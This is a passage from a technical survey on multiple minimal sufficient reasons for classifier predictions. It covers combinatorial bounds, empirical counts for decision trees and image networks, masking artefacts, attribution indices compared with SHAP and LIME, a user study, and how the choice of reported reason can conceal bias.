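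When the number of features n is even, a prediction for one individual can have at most C(n,n/2) minimal sufficient reasons, where C(n,k) is the number of ways to choose k features from n. Chockler and colleagues get this limit from Sperner's theorem, which has a short proof. If we add the features to an empty set one at a time in random order, the growing set can equal at most one minimal reason along the way, because every later set contains that reason and no minimal reason contains another. The probabilities of reaching each minimal reason therefore add up to at most 1. A particular set of k features turns up with probability 1/C(n,k), which is at least 1/C(n,n/2), so there can be at most C(n,n/2) minimal reasons.

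For large n, this limit is close to

$$\binom{n}{n/2}\approx\frac{2^n}{\sqrt{\pi n/2}},$$

which matches the growth rate that Bassan and colleagues give for both minimal and smallest reasons. With 100 features, it is about 10²⁹.

The number also depends on the instance. Here is the same ten-feature rule applied to instances with different numbers of 1s:

| Features equal to 1 | Output | Minimal reasons |
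|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 252 |
| 8 | 1 | 56 |
| 6 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 28 |
| 0 | 0 | 210 |

If a classifier predicts positive when at least five of ten binary features are 1, an instance with exactly five 1s has only one minimal reason, which consists of all five. In an instance with eight 1s, any five of them form a minimal reason. If all 1,024 possible inputs are equally likely, 45% have a single minimal reason and 55% have more than one, with an average of about 11 per input.

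### How many reasons a decision tree can have

A decision tree can also give one individual a huge number of minimal reasons, even when it applies only a few tests to each individual. Consider a full tree of depth 5 with 31 tests, each on a different yes/no feature. Each test in the bottom row outputs the value of its feature. The individual being explained has the value 1 for all 31 features, so every branch leads to the output 1 as long as no feature changes.

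There are two ways to guarantee the output from any test above the bottom row. One is to freeze the tested feature and guarantee the output of the branch it leads to. The other is to leave the feature free and guarantee the output of both branches. If a subtree of depth d has N(d) minimal reasons, then

$$N(d+1)=N(d)+N(d)^2,\qquad N(1)=1.$$

This gives 1, 2, 6, 42 and 1,806 minimal reasons for depths 1 to 5. At depth 5, where an individual goes through five tests, only two of the 1,806 reasons have the smallest size, five features, because guaranteeing both branches usually takes many more.

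*On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* proves that an instance of a tree with n features and depth log₂(n+1) can have at least (3/2)^((n+1)/2) minimal reasons, rounded down, which is 656 for 31 features. The paper states this bound for every instance of a suitable tree, but some instances have fewer reasons. In the tree "if x₁ then x₃, else x₂", the instance (1,0,1) has only one minimal reason, {x₁, x₃}, while the bound would require at least two.

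The number of smallest reasons can also grow exponentially with the number of features. For any odd n, the paper describes a tree with n features and 2n + 1 nodes in which some instance has 2^((n−1)/2) smallest reasons. (The printed exponent is √(n−1), which can't be right because it doesn't give a whole number of reasons for n = 3.) With 21 features and 43 nodes, that instance has 1,024 smallest reasons.

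### Counts for trained decision trees

The most extensive counts for trees on real data come from the experiments in the same 2021 paper, which used 90 public datasets. For each dataset, the researchers trained ten trees, each on 90% of the data, and took up to 100 instances per tree from the remaining 10%.

They counted the minimal reasons without listing them. They wrote the requirement to block every leaf of another class as a logical formula, then translated it into a second formula with exactly one solution for each minimal reason. To count the solutions, they used D4, a program that reorganises a formula so that it can count independent parts separately and multiply the results. But they listed the smallest reasons one by one, with the MaxSAT method from the previous section.

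The paper prints detailed results for 12 datasets. These are seven of them:

| Dataset | Minimal reasons, median | Minimal reasons, maximum | Smallest reasons, median | Smallest reasons, maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 16 | 444 | 2 | 21 |
| contraceptive | 20.5 | 4,272 | 2 | 48 |
| recidivism | 10,387 | 9.7 million | 2 | 144 |
| spambase | 15,712 | 2.5 billion | 4 | 384 |
| christine | 63,108 | 2.2 trillion | 2 | 4,096 |
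| mnist38 (digits 3 and 8) | 14.8 million | 16.9 trillion | 32 | 3,072 |
| lending loan | 459 trillion | 9.4 × 10³⁰ | 3 | 192 |

A median of 2 smallest reasons means that at least half of the individuals had two or more reasons tied for smallest. This was true of all ten datasets with a reported median. Keeping only the smallest reasons usually still leaves more than one, though it shortens the list greatly, from 10,387 to 2 for a typical person in the recidivism data.

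One image of a handwritten digit had 482,185,073,664 minimal reasons. The paper shows two of them, which differ in many pixels.

A modest number of independent choices can produce such counts. Many of the maximum tie counts are products of small factors: 4,096 is 2¹², 3,072 is 3 × 2¹⁰ and 384 is 3 × 2⁷. The paper doesn't examine this pattern, but one would expect it if the smallest reasons differed by independent swaps of conditions. For example, twelve places with two interchangeable conditions each would give 4,096 ties.

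Reasons for the same individual also tend to share features. In the COMPAS data, the median reason had six conditions, and the median number of necessary conditions, which appear in every reason, was three. For mnist38, the medians were 19 and 8. But the median number of conditions that appeared in at least one reason was 93.5 for mnist38, so the reasons could still vary a lot in their other conditions.

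Contrastive sets can be much easier to list than minimal reasons because there can be far fewer of them. In the lending data, the median number per person was 157 for minimal contrastive sets and 459 trillion for minimal reasons. For COMPAS, the medians were close, at 13 and 16.

#### Why these counts may be too high for other trees

The researchers chose the 12 datasets from those with many instances or many features, so the other 78 may have fewer ties. They also set no limit on the trees' depth. The recidivism trees had almost 14,000 nodes on average but only 63% accuracy. A shorter tree would test fewer conditions and probably allow fewer alternative reasons.

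The counts are also for yes/no conditions, not for columns of the original table. Suppose a tree first tests whether someone has more than three prior offences and, if not, whether they have more than one. Anyone who passes either test and is under 25 gets the prediction "will reoffend". For a 20-year-old with five prior offences, there are two smallest reasons if each condition is a separate feature:

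- under 25, and more than three prior offences
- under 25, and more than one prior offence

Both reasons use the same columns, age and prior offences. The second condition follows from the first, so a person who knows what the conditions mean wouldn't see them as rival explanations. The share of individuals with a tie between different sets of columns is probably lower than one would infer from the medians, but the paper doesn't report it.

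#### Newer counts for trees and forests

*Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) uses a form of logic programming to list explanations for 100 instances from each of 20 datasets. It limits tree depth to 6 and time to 100 seconds per instance. The method handled every decision tree, but often failed to list all the explanations for random forests of 100 trees. The average counts for forests include only the instances that finished. Instances with many explanations are likely to take longest, so these averages are probably too low.

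*Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (2026) reports fewer than ten shortest "general necessary reasons" per decision on 17 of 19 datasets. These reasons describe the smallest changes that would flip the decision, so they are closer to contrastive sets than to sufficient ones. A decision can have few of them and still have many minimal sufficient reasons, as the 59-node tree in the previous section showed.

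### Counts for image classifiers

The image counts cover masked reasons, so they carry no strict guarantee. They also don't measure ties as defined here, because the explanations found for one image can differ in size.

In *One Explanation is Not Enough* (2020), Shitole, Li and colleagues divided each of 50,000 ImageNet photographs into a grid of 49 patches. They accepted a set of patches if VGG, an image network from 2014, kept at least 90% of its original confidence in the label when given only those patches, and if no smaller part of the set met that threshold. They looked for such sets with a beam search, which builds up several promising sets in parallel, one patch at a time.

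For about 80% of the photographs, they found a set of at most ten patches, or a fifth of the image. To avoid counting near-copies, they counted two sets separately only if the sets shared no patches or, in a looser version, at most one.

#### Two tables that disagree

The paper gives the number of explanations per image in two tables, one with averages and one with percentages. These are the results for the widest search:

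| Shared patches allowed | Average number | Most common number | Images with exactly one |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1.87 | 2 | 79% |
| one | 4.51 | 3 | 59% |

The last column contradicts the one before it. If 79% of the images have exactly one explanation, the most common number is one, not two.

The averages don't match the percentages either. With no shared patches, a further 15% of the images have two explanations, 2% have three and 1% have four. To bring the average up to 1.87, the remaining 3% would need about 23 explanations each, which the paper's variance of 1.01 rules out.

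The percentages look more reliable. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), a later summary of the group's work, reports that about 30% of images have more than one explanation when one shared patch is allowed. The percentage table gives 31% with two to five. The summary mentions 5,000 images, not 50,000, so it isn't clear how many images the figures cover. Shitole and colleagues conclude that images have an average of two explanations without overlap and five with a little overlap, but these averages are probably too high.

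#### How much the acceptance rule matters

In the 2025 version of their paper on MultEX, Chockler and colleagues object to the confidence threshold. A set of patches can keep 90% of the original confidence in "racket" even though the network ranks another label higher. They argue that such a set doesn't explain the classification, and that with a low enough threshold any set of patches would count as an explanation. MultEX accepts a set only if the original label still comes first.

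They ran both methods on ResNet50, a network from 2015, and allowed no overlap between explanations. The table gives the share of images with more than one explanation, calculated from their counts.

| Photographs | Shitole's method, 90% of confidence | MultEX, label first and 90% of confidence | MultEX, label first only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (3,923) | 30% | 48% | 92% |
| Pascal VOC (1,449) | 21% | 36% | 80% |
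| ECSSD (1,000) | 27% | 45% | 84% |

So with the same network and photographs, it can be rare or common for a photograph to have several explanations. Dropping the confidence requirement changed how often this happened more than changing the search method did.

The objection is right in principle, but it matters less at the 90% threshold that Shitole and colleagues used. There, the original label still came first for 94% of their method's explanations on ImageNet, and for 84% and 86% on the other two collections. When Chockler and colleagues lowered the threshold to 1%, the figure fell to 1–2%, and one explanation had the original label in 831st place. That shows how badly the method behaves at an extreme setting rather than in normal use.

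Their own rule is lenient in another way, because with 1,000 possible labels, a label can come first with very low confidence. A patch that gives the network only weak evidence may therefore count as an explanation. The fall from 92% to 48% on ImageNet suggests that many of the extra explanations rest on such weak evidence.

They also criticise the older method for finding potentially thousands of explanations for one image, citing Jiang, Khorram and Li (2022), *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods*. But the thousands in that paper are "subexplanations", parts of an explanation that still give the network at least half of its original confidence. The average number of actual explanations per image was between 6.8 and 12.6.

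#### Why some networks have more explanations

Jiang and colleagues applied the patch method to 13 networks and 5,000 ImageNet photographs, counting explanations even if they overlapped heavily. Some of their results were:

| Network | Explanations per image | Patches per explanation |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet50, older training | 6.76 | 7.28 |
| ResNet50, newer training (three versions) | 9.52–11.01 | 5.94–6.37 |
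| DeiT-S, a transformer | 8.95 | 7.72 |
| DeiT-S, trained to imitate another network | 10.22 | 5.77 |
| LeViT-256 | 12.59 | 5.50 |

The newer ResNet50 versions, which were trained on more heavily altered copies of the images, had more explanations, and each explanation needed fewer patches. Jiang and colleagues see this as a sign of robustness, because a network with several ways to recognise a bird can still do so when a branch hides its head. On this view, an image classifier with only one explanation for a prediction would be less robust.

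Some transformers had fewer and larger explanations but were still robust, losing confidence only gradually as patches were removed. Jiang and colleagues found that the way a network rescales its internal signals strongly affects how fast its confidence falls.

#### Concepts instead of patches

In 2026, Canizales and colleagues counted the minimal sets of named concepts that preserve a prediction when all other concepts are erased. For photographs of cars that ResNet18 classified correctly, they found an average of 548 sets per image, drawn from a vocabulary of 300 concepts. For satellite images of lakes that VGG19 mistook for pasture, the average was over 10,000.

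The complete lists may be longer. The first search stopped after at most 250 steps and found about 43 sets per car image. The researchers found most of the others by testing each car's sets on all the other cars.

But the number also depends on the method used to erase the concepts. With a different method, the same search found only 92 sets per car image. Related concepts may also inflate the counts. For instance, the vocabulary includes both "harbour" and "bay", so the same stretch of water could support two different sets.

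These measurements are recent, but VGG19 and ResNet18 date from 2014 and 2015, so the results don't show how many minimal reasons a prediction by a current large model would have.

### Real ties and false ones

Some ties reflect the model's actual rule. Camburu and colleagues describe a hand-written model that scores the taste of a beer from a review. It attaches each sentiment word to the nearest visible word for an aspect of the beer, such as "tastes" or "smell". If several positive words belong to the same aspect, only the strongest counts. "Good" and "refreshing" are each worth 0.6, so the model gives "Tastes good, refreshing" a score of 0.6. Either sentiment word would produce that score without the other, so the review has two smallest reasons, {tastes, good} and {tastes, refreshing}.

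Alternative rules like these often lead to several minimal reasons. Those reasons tie for smallest only if they contain the same number of features, as in the two-block classifier that Arenas and colleagues use in a proof.

A threshold produces ties between minimal reasons because it treats features as interchangeable. The rule that needs five out of ten features has only one route to the output, but swapping any feature in a minimal reason for one outside it that also has the favourable value gives another minimal reason.

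Duplicated information can create a tie between two sufficient reasons even when the model uses only one of the features, as with the two always-equal features described earlier. Running the model on artificial rows in which the two features differ can show which one it uses. Once such rows are allowed, the feature that the model ignores is no longer sufficient and the tie disappears. If the tie remains, the model can rely on either feature.

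#### When masking creates the second reason

The beer model also shows how masking can create a false tie. The review "Tastes amazing. The smell is also amazing" gets a taste score of 1. (The paper's figure prints 0.6, but the model's rules give 1, and so does the sum of the Shapley scores.) Masking yields two smallest reasons:

- "tastes" and the first "amazing"
- "tastes" and the second "amazing"

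In the full review, the second "amazing" describes the smell and has no effect on the taste score. But when "smell" is masked, "tastes" becomes the nearest visible aspect word, so the model attaches the second "amazing" to it.

A stricter check, which restores some of the masked words, exposes the problem. If "smell" is restored alongside "tastes" and the second "amazing", while the first "amazing" stays masked, the second "amazing" describes the smell again and the taste score falls to 0. The first "amazing" passes this check because it stays next to "tastes" whichever other words are restored. Both reasons for the "good, refreshing" review also pass.

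Shapley scores can also hint at whether a prediction has several minimal reasons. Camburu and colleagues report 0.42 for the first "amazing" and 0.08 for the second. The second score isn't zero because the Shapley calculation also uses reviews with "smell" masked.

Image masks can mislead in similar ways. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* warns that black or grey masks add edges to the picture, and that networks respond strongly to edges. Blurring the hidden area avoids this, but a weak blur may leave the object recognisable to the network, so a set of patches can look sufficient when it isn't. Shitole and colleagues blacked out the hidden patches in their main experiments. When they blurred them instead, more images had an explanation of a given size.

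It can be hard to tell whether a strange explanation is a masking artefact or something the network has learned. Chockler and colleagues show a photograph of a tennis player that ResNet50 labels "racket". MultEX found three separate explanations for this label. Two include part of the racket and have a confidence of about 0.23, while the third is part of the player's shorts and has a confidence of 0.25.

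Chockler and colleagues treat this as a worrying error in the model. That is plausible, since tennis clothes and rackets often appear together in photographs. *Generating visual explanations from deep networks using implicit neural representations* (2025) gives a similar example, where a network's five explanations for "boat" include water and blue sky. But from a single masked photograph, we can't rule out that the model predicted a racket because of the shape of the visible patch rather than the shorts. Checking whether the label stays the same under several different masks would help to settle this.

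Better evidence comes from a case involving chest X-rays. *From Heatmaps to Structured Explanations of Image Classifiers* studied a network trained on more than 10,000 images to detect COVID-19. For some patients, a character printed in the corner was enough for a positive result, even with the chest blurred. After the researchers removed the printed characters from the data, networks performed significantly better on new images. This suggests that the network really used the character as a shortcut, and that the positive results were not just an effect of the blurring.

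## What to report when there are several minimal reasons

If a prediction has several minimal reasons, they are all correct, so the choice of which to report must depend on something else. A loan applicant may want one short sentence, while an auditor looking for discrimination may need the whole list.

### Choosing one reason

The simplest option is to report whichever reason the search finds first, but this can leave out a lot. In an example from PyXAI's documentation, a decision tree trained on the COMPAS data predicts that a man over 45 with no prior offences won't reoffend within two years. PyXAI returns a reason that includes only the type of charge, the number of prior offences and a variable called "score factor". But the prediction has 15 minimal reasons. Five include his sex, seven include the fact that he isn't Hispanic, and four include the fact that he isn't African American.

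The returned reason is correct, but it doesn't show that the other 14 exist. With little extra computation, the software can run the uniqueness test and tell the user whether this is the only reason.

Asking for the smallest reason wouldn't have helped here, because the returned reason already has the fewest conditions. Size also depends on the table's layout. If the bank stored age and purpose in a single column, with values such as "adult borrowing for education", the first loan applicant's three reasons would all have one feature. A shorter reason is easier to read, but it doesn't necessarily matter more than a longer one.

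#### Reasons that suit the reader

*On Preferred Abductive Explanations for Decision Trees and Random Forests* (2022) starts from the idea that the best reason depends on who is reading it. It describes four ways to state a preference:

- List the features a reason may use, leaving out, say, medical terms that a patient wouldn't understand.
- Write a constraint that every reason must satisfy, such as a regulation.
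- Sort the features into layers, so that avoiding the least welcome layer takes priority over everything else.
- Give each feature a cost and look for the reason with the lowest total.

A preferred reason can be longer than the shortest one. Suppose the loan applicant doesn't want a letter that mentions money, and sets a penalty of 1 each for age and purpose, 3 for credit score and 5 for bank balance. The three reasons then have total penalties of 2, 3 and 5, so the program returns {age, purpose}.

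The existing deletion algorithm can handle layers by trying to drop the least welcome features first, because the order in which it tests features determines which ones it keeps. Finding the reason with the lowest total weight is harder, because it includes finding the smallest reason as the special case where all weights are equal.

The paper's 2022 experiments measured how much costs narrow the choice of reasons in random forests. They used "majoritary" reasons, which are sets of conditions that are sufficient for more than half of the trees individually. Such a set is sufficient for the forest but may contain conditions the forest doesn't need. The table gives the average number of best reasons per instance under different costs.

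| Dataset | All costs equal | Costs from SHAP | Costs from global importance | Costs from word frequency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| divorce | 41.6 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.0 |
| COMPAS | 6.0 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.4 |
| employee | 8.9 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 4.4 |
| placement | 50.7 | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.2 |
| heart | 41.7 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.4 |

The averages cover only instances for which the solver listed every best reason within 60 seconds, so the first column is probably too low. Still, the drop is less impressive than it looks, because almost any set of costs that differ between nearly all features would make exact ties rare. The costs came from SHAP scores, the forest's global feature importance, and how common the words in each feature's name are. The experiment shows that preferences can produce a single answer, but no real users took part, so it didn't test whether people like that answer.

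If a bank refuses a loan and one reason mentions that the applicant is over fifty, the paper advises looking for another reason, because nobody can change their age. This advice could mislead people. Suppose {over fifty} and {low income} are both minimal reasons for the refusal. If the bank reports only {low income}, and the applicant finds a better-paid job and reapplies, the bank will refuse again because being over fifty is enough by itself. An applicant who wants to know what to change needs a contrastive set, which here would have to include age.

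#### Reasons that cover more cases

Another way to choose is to prefer reasons that apply to many people. *Most General Explanations of Tree Ensembles (Extended Version)* (2025) looks for the most general reason for a prediction by a random forest or boosted trees. These reasons can include a range, such as "a credit score above 700". The paper's experiments show that finding such reasons is feasible in practice.

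Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues, in *On the Computation of Example-Based Abductive Explanations for Random Forests*, let the user supply reference cases and require the reason to cover enough of them. A loan officer, for instance, might supply past applications and get a reason that also explains many of them. The reason is still strictly sufficient, but the extra requirement moves the problem of finding it to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, above NP.

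### Reporting all the reasons

Darwiche and Hirth define the "complete reason" for a decision as all its minimal reasons joined by "or". For the loan applicant, it is "age and purpose, or credit score, or bank balance". It can often be shortened, as for Greg, the college applicant with two minimal reasons, whose complete reason is "passed the exam, and either applied before or worked". Unlike a single minimal reason, the complete reason is unique, apart from rewording.

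For some models, a program can build it without listing the minimal reasons. Darwiche and Hirth start from a decision diagram or a similar circuit, in which each step tests one feature and continues differently for yes and no. Their method has two steps:

1. At each test, add a third option in which both continuations lead to the decision, so that the tested feature doesn't matter.
2. Delete every condition that the instance doesn't meet.

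A diagram for the rule "X and Z, or Y and not Z" can test Z first, then X if Z holds or Y if it doesn't. The first step adds "X and Y", which guarantees a yes whatever Z is. For an instance in which X, Y and Z all hold, the second step deletes "Y and not Z" because Z holds. This leaves "X, and either Y or Z", so the minimal reasons are {X, Z} and {X, Y}.

The first step matters because {X, Y} doesn't appear in the rule as written. Darwiche and Hirth point out that the algorithm Shih and colleagues used to list PI-explanations could miss reasons like {X, Y}.

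Both steps take time proportional to the size of the circuit, even if the decision has exponentially many minimal reasons. The result is compact, and a computer can use it to answer further questions. But nobody could read the 459 trillion minimal reasons behind the decision for a typical person in the lending data, and most people couldn't follow a circuit that encodes them.

Darwiche and Hirth also use minimal reasons to justify sentences of the form "the decision would be the same even if A, because B". Such a sentence is correct if B is the only minimal reason left after change A. The bank could tell the loan applicant, "You would have got this loan even with a low credit score and an empty account, because you are 30 and want it for education." It couldn't give this explanation for a low credit score alone, because {balance} would remain as a second reason. When a decision has only a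 few minimal reasons, two or three such sentences might be easier to follow than a logical formula.

#### Only the necessary and relevant features

A shorter summary lists only the necessary features and the relevant ones. For the man in the COMPAS example, the score factor is the only necessary condition, and 14 other conditions are relevant. The summary at least shows that race and sex appear in some of the reasons, which the single returned reason did not show.

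But this summary doesn't show how the features combine. For the orchid with all four properties, it lists x₄ as necessary and the other three features as relevant. Either x₁ or the pair x₂ and x₃ is enough with x₄, but a reader might guess that any one of the three is. For the loan applicant, the summary gives almost no information, because no feature is necessary and every feature is relevant.

### Turning the reasons into scores

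Several researchers have tried to summarize the list with one number per feature. Yu and colleagues define a feature's formal feature attribution as the share of minimal reasons that contain it. Biradar and colleagues independently proposed three scores, two of which come from the study of voting power. Features correspond to parties in a parliament, and a minimal reason corresponds to a minimal winning coalition, which is a group of parties that loses its majority if any member leaves.

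Write 𝔸 for the collection of minimal reasons and 𝔸ᵢ for those that contain feature i. The Holler-Packel index is the count |𝔸ᵢ|, so formal feature attribution is the same count divided by the number of reasons. The formulas for formal feature attribution (FFA), the Deegan-Packel index (DP) and the responsibility index (R) are

$$\text{FFA}_i=\frac{|\mathbb{A}_i|}{|\mathbb{A}|},\qquad \text{DP}_i=\sum_{S\in\mathbb{A}_i}\frac{1}{|S|},\qquad R_i=\max_{S\in\mathbb{A}_i}\frac{1}{|S|}.$$

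The Deegan-Packel index splits one point equally among the features in each reason. The responsibility index depends only on the smallest reason that contains the feature. Both indices give zero to an irrelevant feature.

| Instance | Feature | FFA | Deegan-Packel | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan applicant | age, purpose | 1/3 each | 1/2 each | 1/2 each |
| Loan applicant | credit, balance | 1/3 each | 1 each | 1 each |
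| Orchid | x₄ | 1 | 5/6 | 1/2 |
| Orchid | x₁ | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Orchid | x₂, x₃ | 1/2 each | 1/3 each | 1/3 each |

Biradar and colleagues objected that a single reason can't rank credit score above age. Their Holler-Packel index can't either, because each of the four features is in exactly one reason. The other two indices do rank credit score above age.

The orchid example shows the opposite problem. The responsibility index gives x₁ and x₄ the same score, although x₁ is dispensable and the answer would be no without x₄. Formal feature attribution makes necessary features easy to identify, because a feature has a share of 1 exactly when it is in every reason.

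Yu and colleagues also define a weighted version of formal feature attribution, which is the Deegan-Packel index divided by the number of reasons. In their experiments, it gave almost the same results as the unweighted version after rescaling. The two can differ when the reasons have different sizes, as in the loan applicant's case.

#### What the axioms settle

Biradar and colleagues prove that each index is the only one that satisfies a certain list of axioms. The Holler-Packel and Deegan-Packel indices share three of them:

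- Symmetry: renumbering the features doesn't change their scores.
- Null feature: a feature that is in no minimal reason scores zero.
- Minimal monotonicity: a feature's score depends only on the reasons that contain it, and can't fall if it gains more of them.

The remaining axiom fixes the sum of the scores. Holler-Packel scores must add up to the combined size of all the reasons, which is 4 for the loan applicant. Deegan-Packel scores must add up to the number of reasons, which is 3. Each total is just the sum its index already produces, so the theorems give little help in choosing between the two.

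Biradar and colleagues prove that the other three axioms are incompatible with requiring the scores to add up to 1, although it would be more natural if they did, as shares of responsibility do. A small example shows why. If {x₁} is the only minimal reason, x₁ must score 1. In an instance with two minimal reasons, {x₁} and {x₂}, the reasons containing x₁ are the same as before, so x₁ still scores 1. By the same argument x₂ scores 1, and the total is 2.

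Formal feature attribution avoids this by giving up monotonicity. The share of x₁ falls from 1 to 1/2 when {x₂} becomes another minimal reason, although the minimal reasons containing x₁ have not changed. Formal feature attribution ranks features within one prediction the same way as Holler-Packel, but comparing a share of 1/2 for one applicant with a share of 1 for another is risky.

The responsibility index has different axioms. A feature scores 1 if the only minimal reason containing it is the feature by itself, and a feature in a smaller reason scores at least as high as one in a larger reason. Merging several features into one can't raise their combined score. If the bank merged age and purpose, the new column would score 1, the sum of their separate scores of 1/2.

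#### What the scores lose

Scores can't show which features work together. The rules "x₁ and x₂, or x₃ and x₄" and "x₁ and x₃, or x₂ and x₄" both give every feature a score of 1/2 on all three measures in the table for an instance in which all four features are 1. But {x₁, x₂} guarantees the output only under the first rule. A person who takes the two top-scoring features as an explanation may therefore get a set that isn't sufficient.

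A feature's count also rises with the number of interchangeable partners it has. Suppose a bank accepts anyone with a good credit score, and also any adult who brings at least one of ten documents. If an adult with a good score brings all ten, the acceptance has 11 minimal reasons. One is {credit} and the other ten each pair age with a document, so age is counted ten times and credit once.

| Feature | FFA | Deegan-Packel | Responsibility |
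|---|---|---|---|
| credit | 1/11 | 1 | 1 |
| age | 10/11 | 5 | 1/2 |
| each document | 1/11 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Credit alone is a sufficient reason, but formal feature attribution gives it the same score as a single document and a much lower score than age. Only the responsibility index ranks it first. Cuartas Granada and colleagues suggest formal feature attribution as an alternative to reporting a smallest reason, and call it an "unbiased" measure of each feature's influence. It is unbiased in that it treats all reasons equally, but as a result, a designer who splits one requirement into ten variants changes every feature's score.

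Scores are most useful when the list of minimal reasons is too long to read, but using them doesn't avoid the work of finding the list. Even deciding whether a feature's share is above zero means deciding whether the feature is relevant, which is hard for many models.

### How the scores compare with SHAP and LIME

LIME is a popular tool that fits a simple linear model to the classifier's outputs near the instance and uses that model's weights as feature scores. In 2023, Yu and colleagues compared LIME and SHAP with exact formal feature attribution for boosted trees trained on 11 tabular datasets. They measured agreement between feature rankings with Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for reversed ones and around 0 for unrelated ones. Dataset averages ranged from −0.36 to 0.22 for LIME and from −0.39 to 0.27 for SHAP. Even for logistic regression models that predict software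 defects, the averages ranged from −0.13 to 0.05.

So the rankings have almost nothing in common. Yu and colleagues conclude that LIME and SHAP are "quite erroneous", but this assumes that formal feature attribution is correct. The three methods measure different things, as the dispute over Shapley scores and relevance showed.

In one of their examples, a boosted-tree model predicts that a separated salesman with a bachelor's degree earns less than $50,000. His two minimal reasons are {education, working hours} and {education, marital status}. Education appears in both, so its share is 1. It is the most important feature by this measure, but neither LIME nor SHAP ranks it first. Both also give weight to the family relationship, which is irrelevant to the prediction.

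Another of their examples points to a weakness in their measure. For a defendant recorded as African American in the COMPAS data, formal feature attribution ranks "Asian", which is set to no for him, as the most important feature. The data use a separate yes/no column for each group, and a strict reason must hold even for inputs with two of these columns set to yes. The high score may therefore come from ruling out combinations that don't occur in the data.

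Yu and colleagues also tested what happens when there isn't time to list every reason. On images of the digits 1 and 3 shrunk to 100 pixels, ten seconds of listing gave a Kendall's tau of 0.49 with the exact ranking, hardly better than SHAP's 0.48. After 20 minutes it was 0.80. They had no exact ranking for full-size images, so they compared shorter runs with a two-hour run of the same algorithm, which can show that the ranking stabilizes but not that it is correct.

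#### A model built to fool the explainers

Biradar and colleagues tested their indices on classifiers that Slack and colleagues had designed to hide discrimination. Such a classifier first predicts whether an input is real data, then uses only race or gender if so and harmless features otherwise. LIME and SHAP probe a model with many artificial inputs, so they mostly see the harmless behaviour.

The table shows how often the protected feature ranked first, or tied for first, in the test data.

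| Data and attack | Attacked method | Responsibility | Holler-Packel | Deegan-Packel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race, attack on LIME | 0% | 92.1% | 84.5% | 84.5% |
| COMPAS, race, attack on SHAP | 41.6% | 94.6% | 86.7% | 86.7% |
| German Credit, gender, attack on LIME | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The responsibility index looks best on COMPAS, but it also ranks features first or joint first more often. In the attack on LIME, it gave each of the two harmless features that rank for 60% of defendants, compared with 16% for the other two indices.

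The experiment shows that scores built from minimal reasons expose a trick designed to fool LIME and SHAP, but not that these scores would withstand a trick designed to fool them. The ten-document example suggests how such a trick could work. A designer could add many interchangeable ways to be accepted, which would shrink a protected feature's share even though that feature is sufficient alone.

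### Do several reasons help people?

Shitole and colleagues tested whether people understand an image classifier better when they see several sufficient sets. Their "structured attention graph" starts with up to three different sets of patches, each with the network's confidence in the label. Below each set, it shows how the confidence changes as patches are removed one at a time.

They recruited 60 engineering students and split them at random into three groups. One group saw these graphs, and the other two saw heatmaps from the methods I-GOS and Grad-CAM, which colour the image by importance. Each question showed a photograph and two partly covered versions of it. The students had to choose which version the network was more likely to give the original label, first without an explanation and then with one.

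| Explanation | Average score out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Structured attention graph | 8.6 |
| I-GOS heatmap | 5.4 |
| Grad-CAM heatmap | 5.3 |

Guessing would give a score of 5, so the heatmaps hardly helped. The graphs took longer to read, but the students who had them were also more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, while those with heatmaps were about equally confident in both.

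But the task suited the graphs, because a graph shows the network's confidence for partly covered versions of the photograph, and the questions were about other partly covered versions. Students could also click on an answer to highlight the parts of the graph that overlapped with it.

To see which parts of the design mattered, Shitole and colleagues recruited another 40 students. Half saw the graph without highlighting, and the other half saw only the sufficient sets, with highlighting but without the confidence drops shown below them. Both groups scored significantly lower than the students who saw the complete graph. Students who saw the graph without highlighting still scored significantly higher than those who saw either heatmap, but the paper reports no such test for the sufficient sets alone. The advantage may therefore come largely from seeing what happens when a set loses a patch,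 rather than from seeing several reasons.

There is also evidence that people can use a single reason better than a list of weights. In the 2018 paper that introduced Anchors, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin reported a user study in which if-then rules helped people predict a model's behaviour on new cases more precisely and with less effort than linear explanations. However, Anchors rules hold only with high probability, and the study didn't test how people react to several competing rules. Neither study tested whether people affected by a decision, such as loan applicants, make better choices when they receive more than one reason.

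### Leaving out a protected attribute

Someone who can choose which correct reasons to report can also choose what to conceal. Darwiche and Hirth show when this matters, using definitions of bias that refer to all the minimal reasons. They call a decision biased if changing only protected features, such as gender or ethnicity, could change it, and a classifier biased if it makes at least one biased decision.

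Their example is a college that admits applicants with good grades who also passed the entrance exam, are male or come from a rich hometown. Sex and hometown are protected. Bob has good grades, failed the exam and comes from a rich hometown, so he has two minimal reasons, {grades, male} and {grades, hometown}. Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich hometown, so hers are {grades, exam} and {grades, hometown}.

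The decision about Bob is biased, because a woman with the same grades and exam result from a poorer town would be rejected. But neither protected feature is necessary, since Bob would still be admitted if only his sex or only his hometown were different. A test that changes one protected feature at a time would therefore miss the bias. The college could answer a complaint about sex by citing {grades, hometown} and a complaint about hometown by citing {grades, male}, and both answers would be correct minimal reasons.

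The decision about Lisa is not biased, since her grades and exam result are enough whatever her sex or hometown. The classifier is still biased, and her second reason proves it. Darwiche and Hirth's two theorems give the general pattern:

| Minimal reasons for one decision | The decision | The classifier |
|---|---|---|
| All contain a protected feature | biased | biased |
| Some do and some don't | not biased | biased |
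| None does | not biased | undetermined |

The first row follows from checking whether the unprotected features, held fixed, are sufficient for the decision. If they are, removing the unnecessary ones leaves a minimal reason without protected features. If they aren't, some change to the protected features alone changes the decision. This one check is therefore enough to tell whether a decision is biased, however many reasons it has.

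The second row follows from minimality. Suppose a minimal reason contains a yes/no protected feature. The rest of the reason is insufficient on its own, so some input matches it and gets a different output. Changing that input's protected feature to the value in the reason restores the original output. The classifier therefore gives different outputs to two inputs that differ only in that feature.

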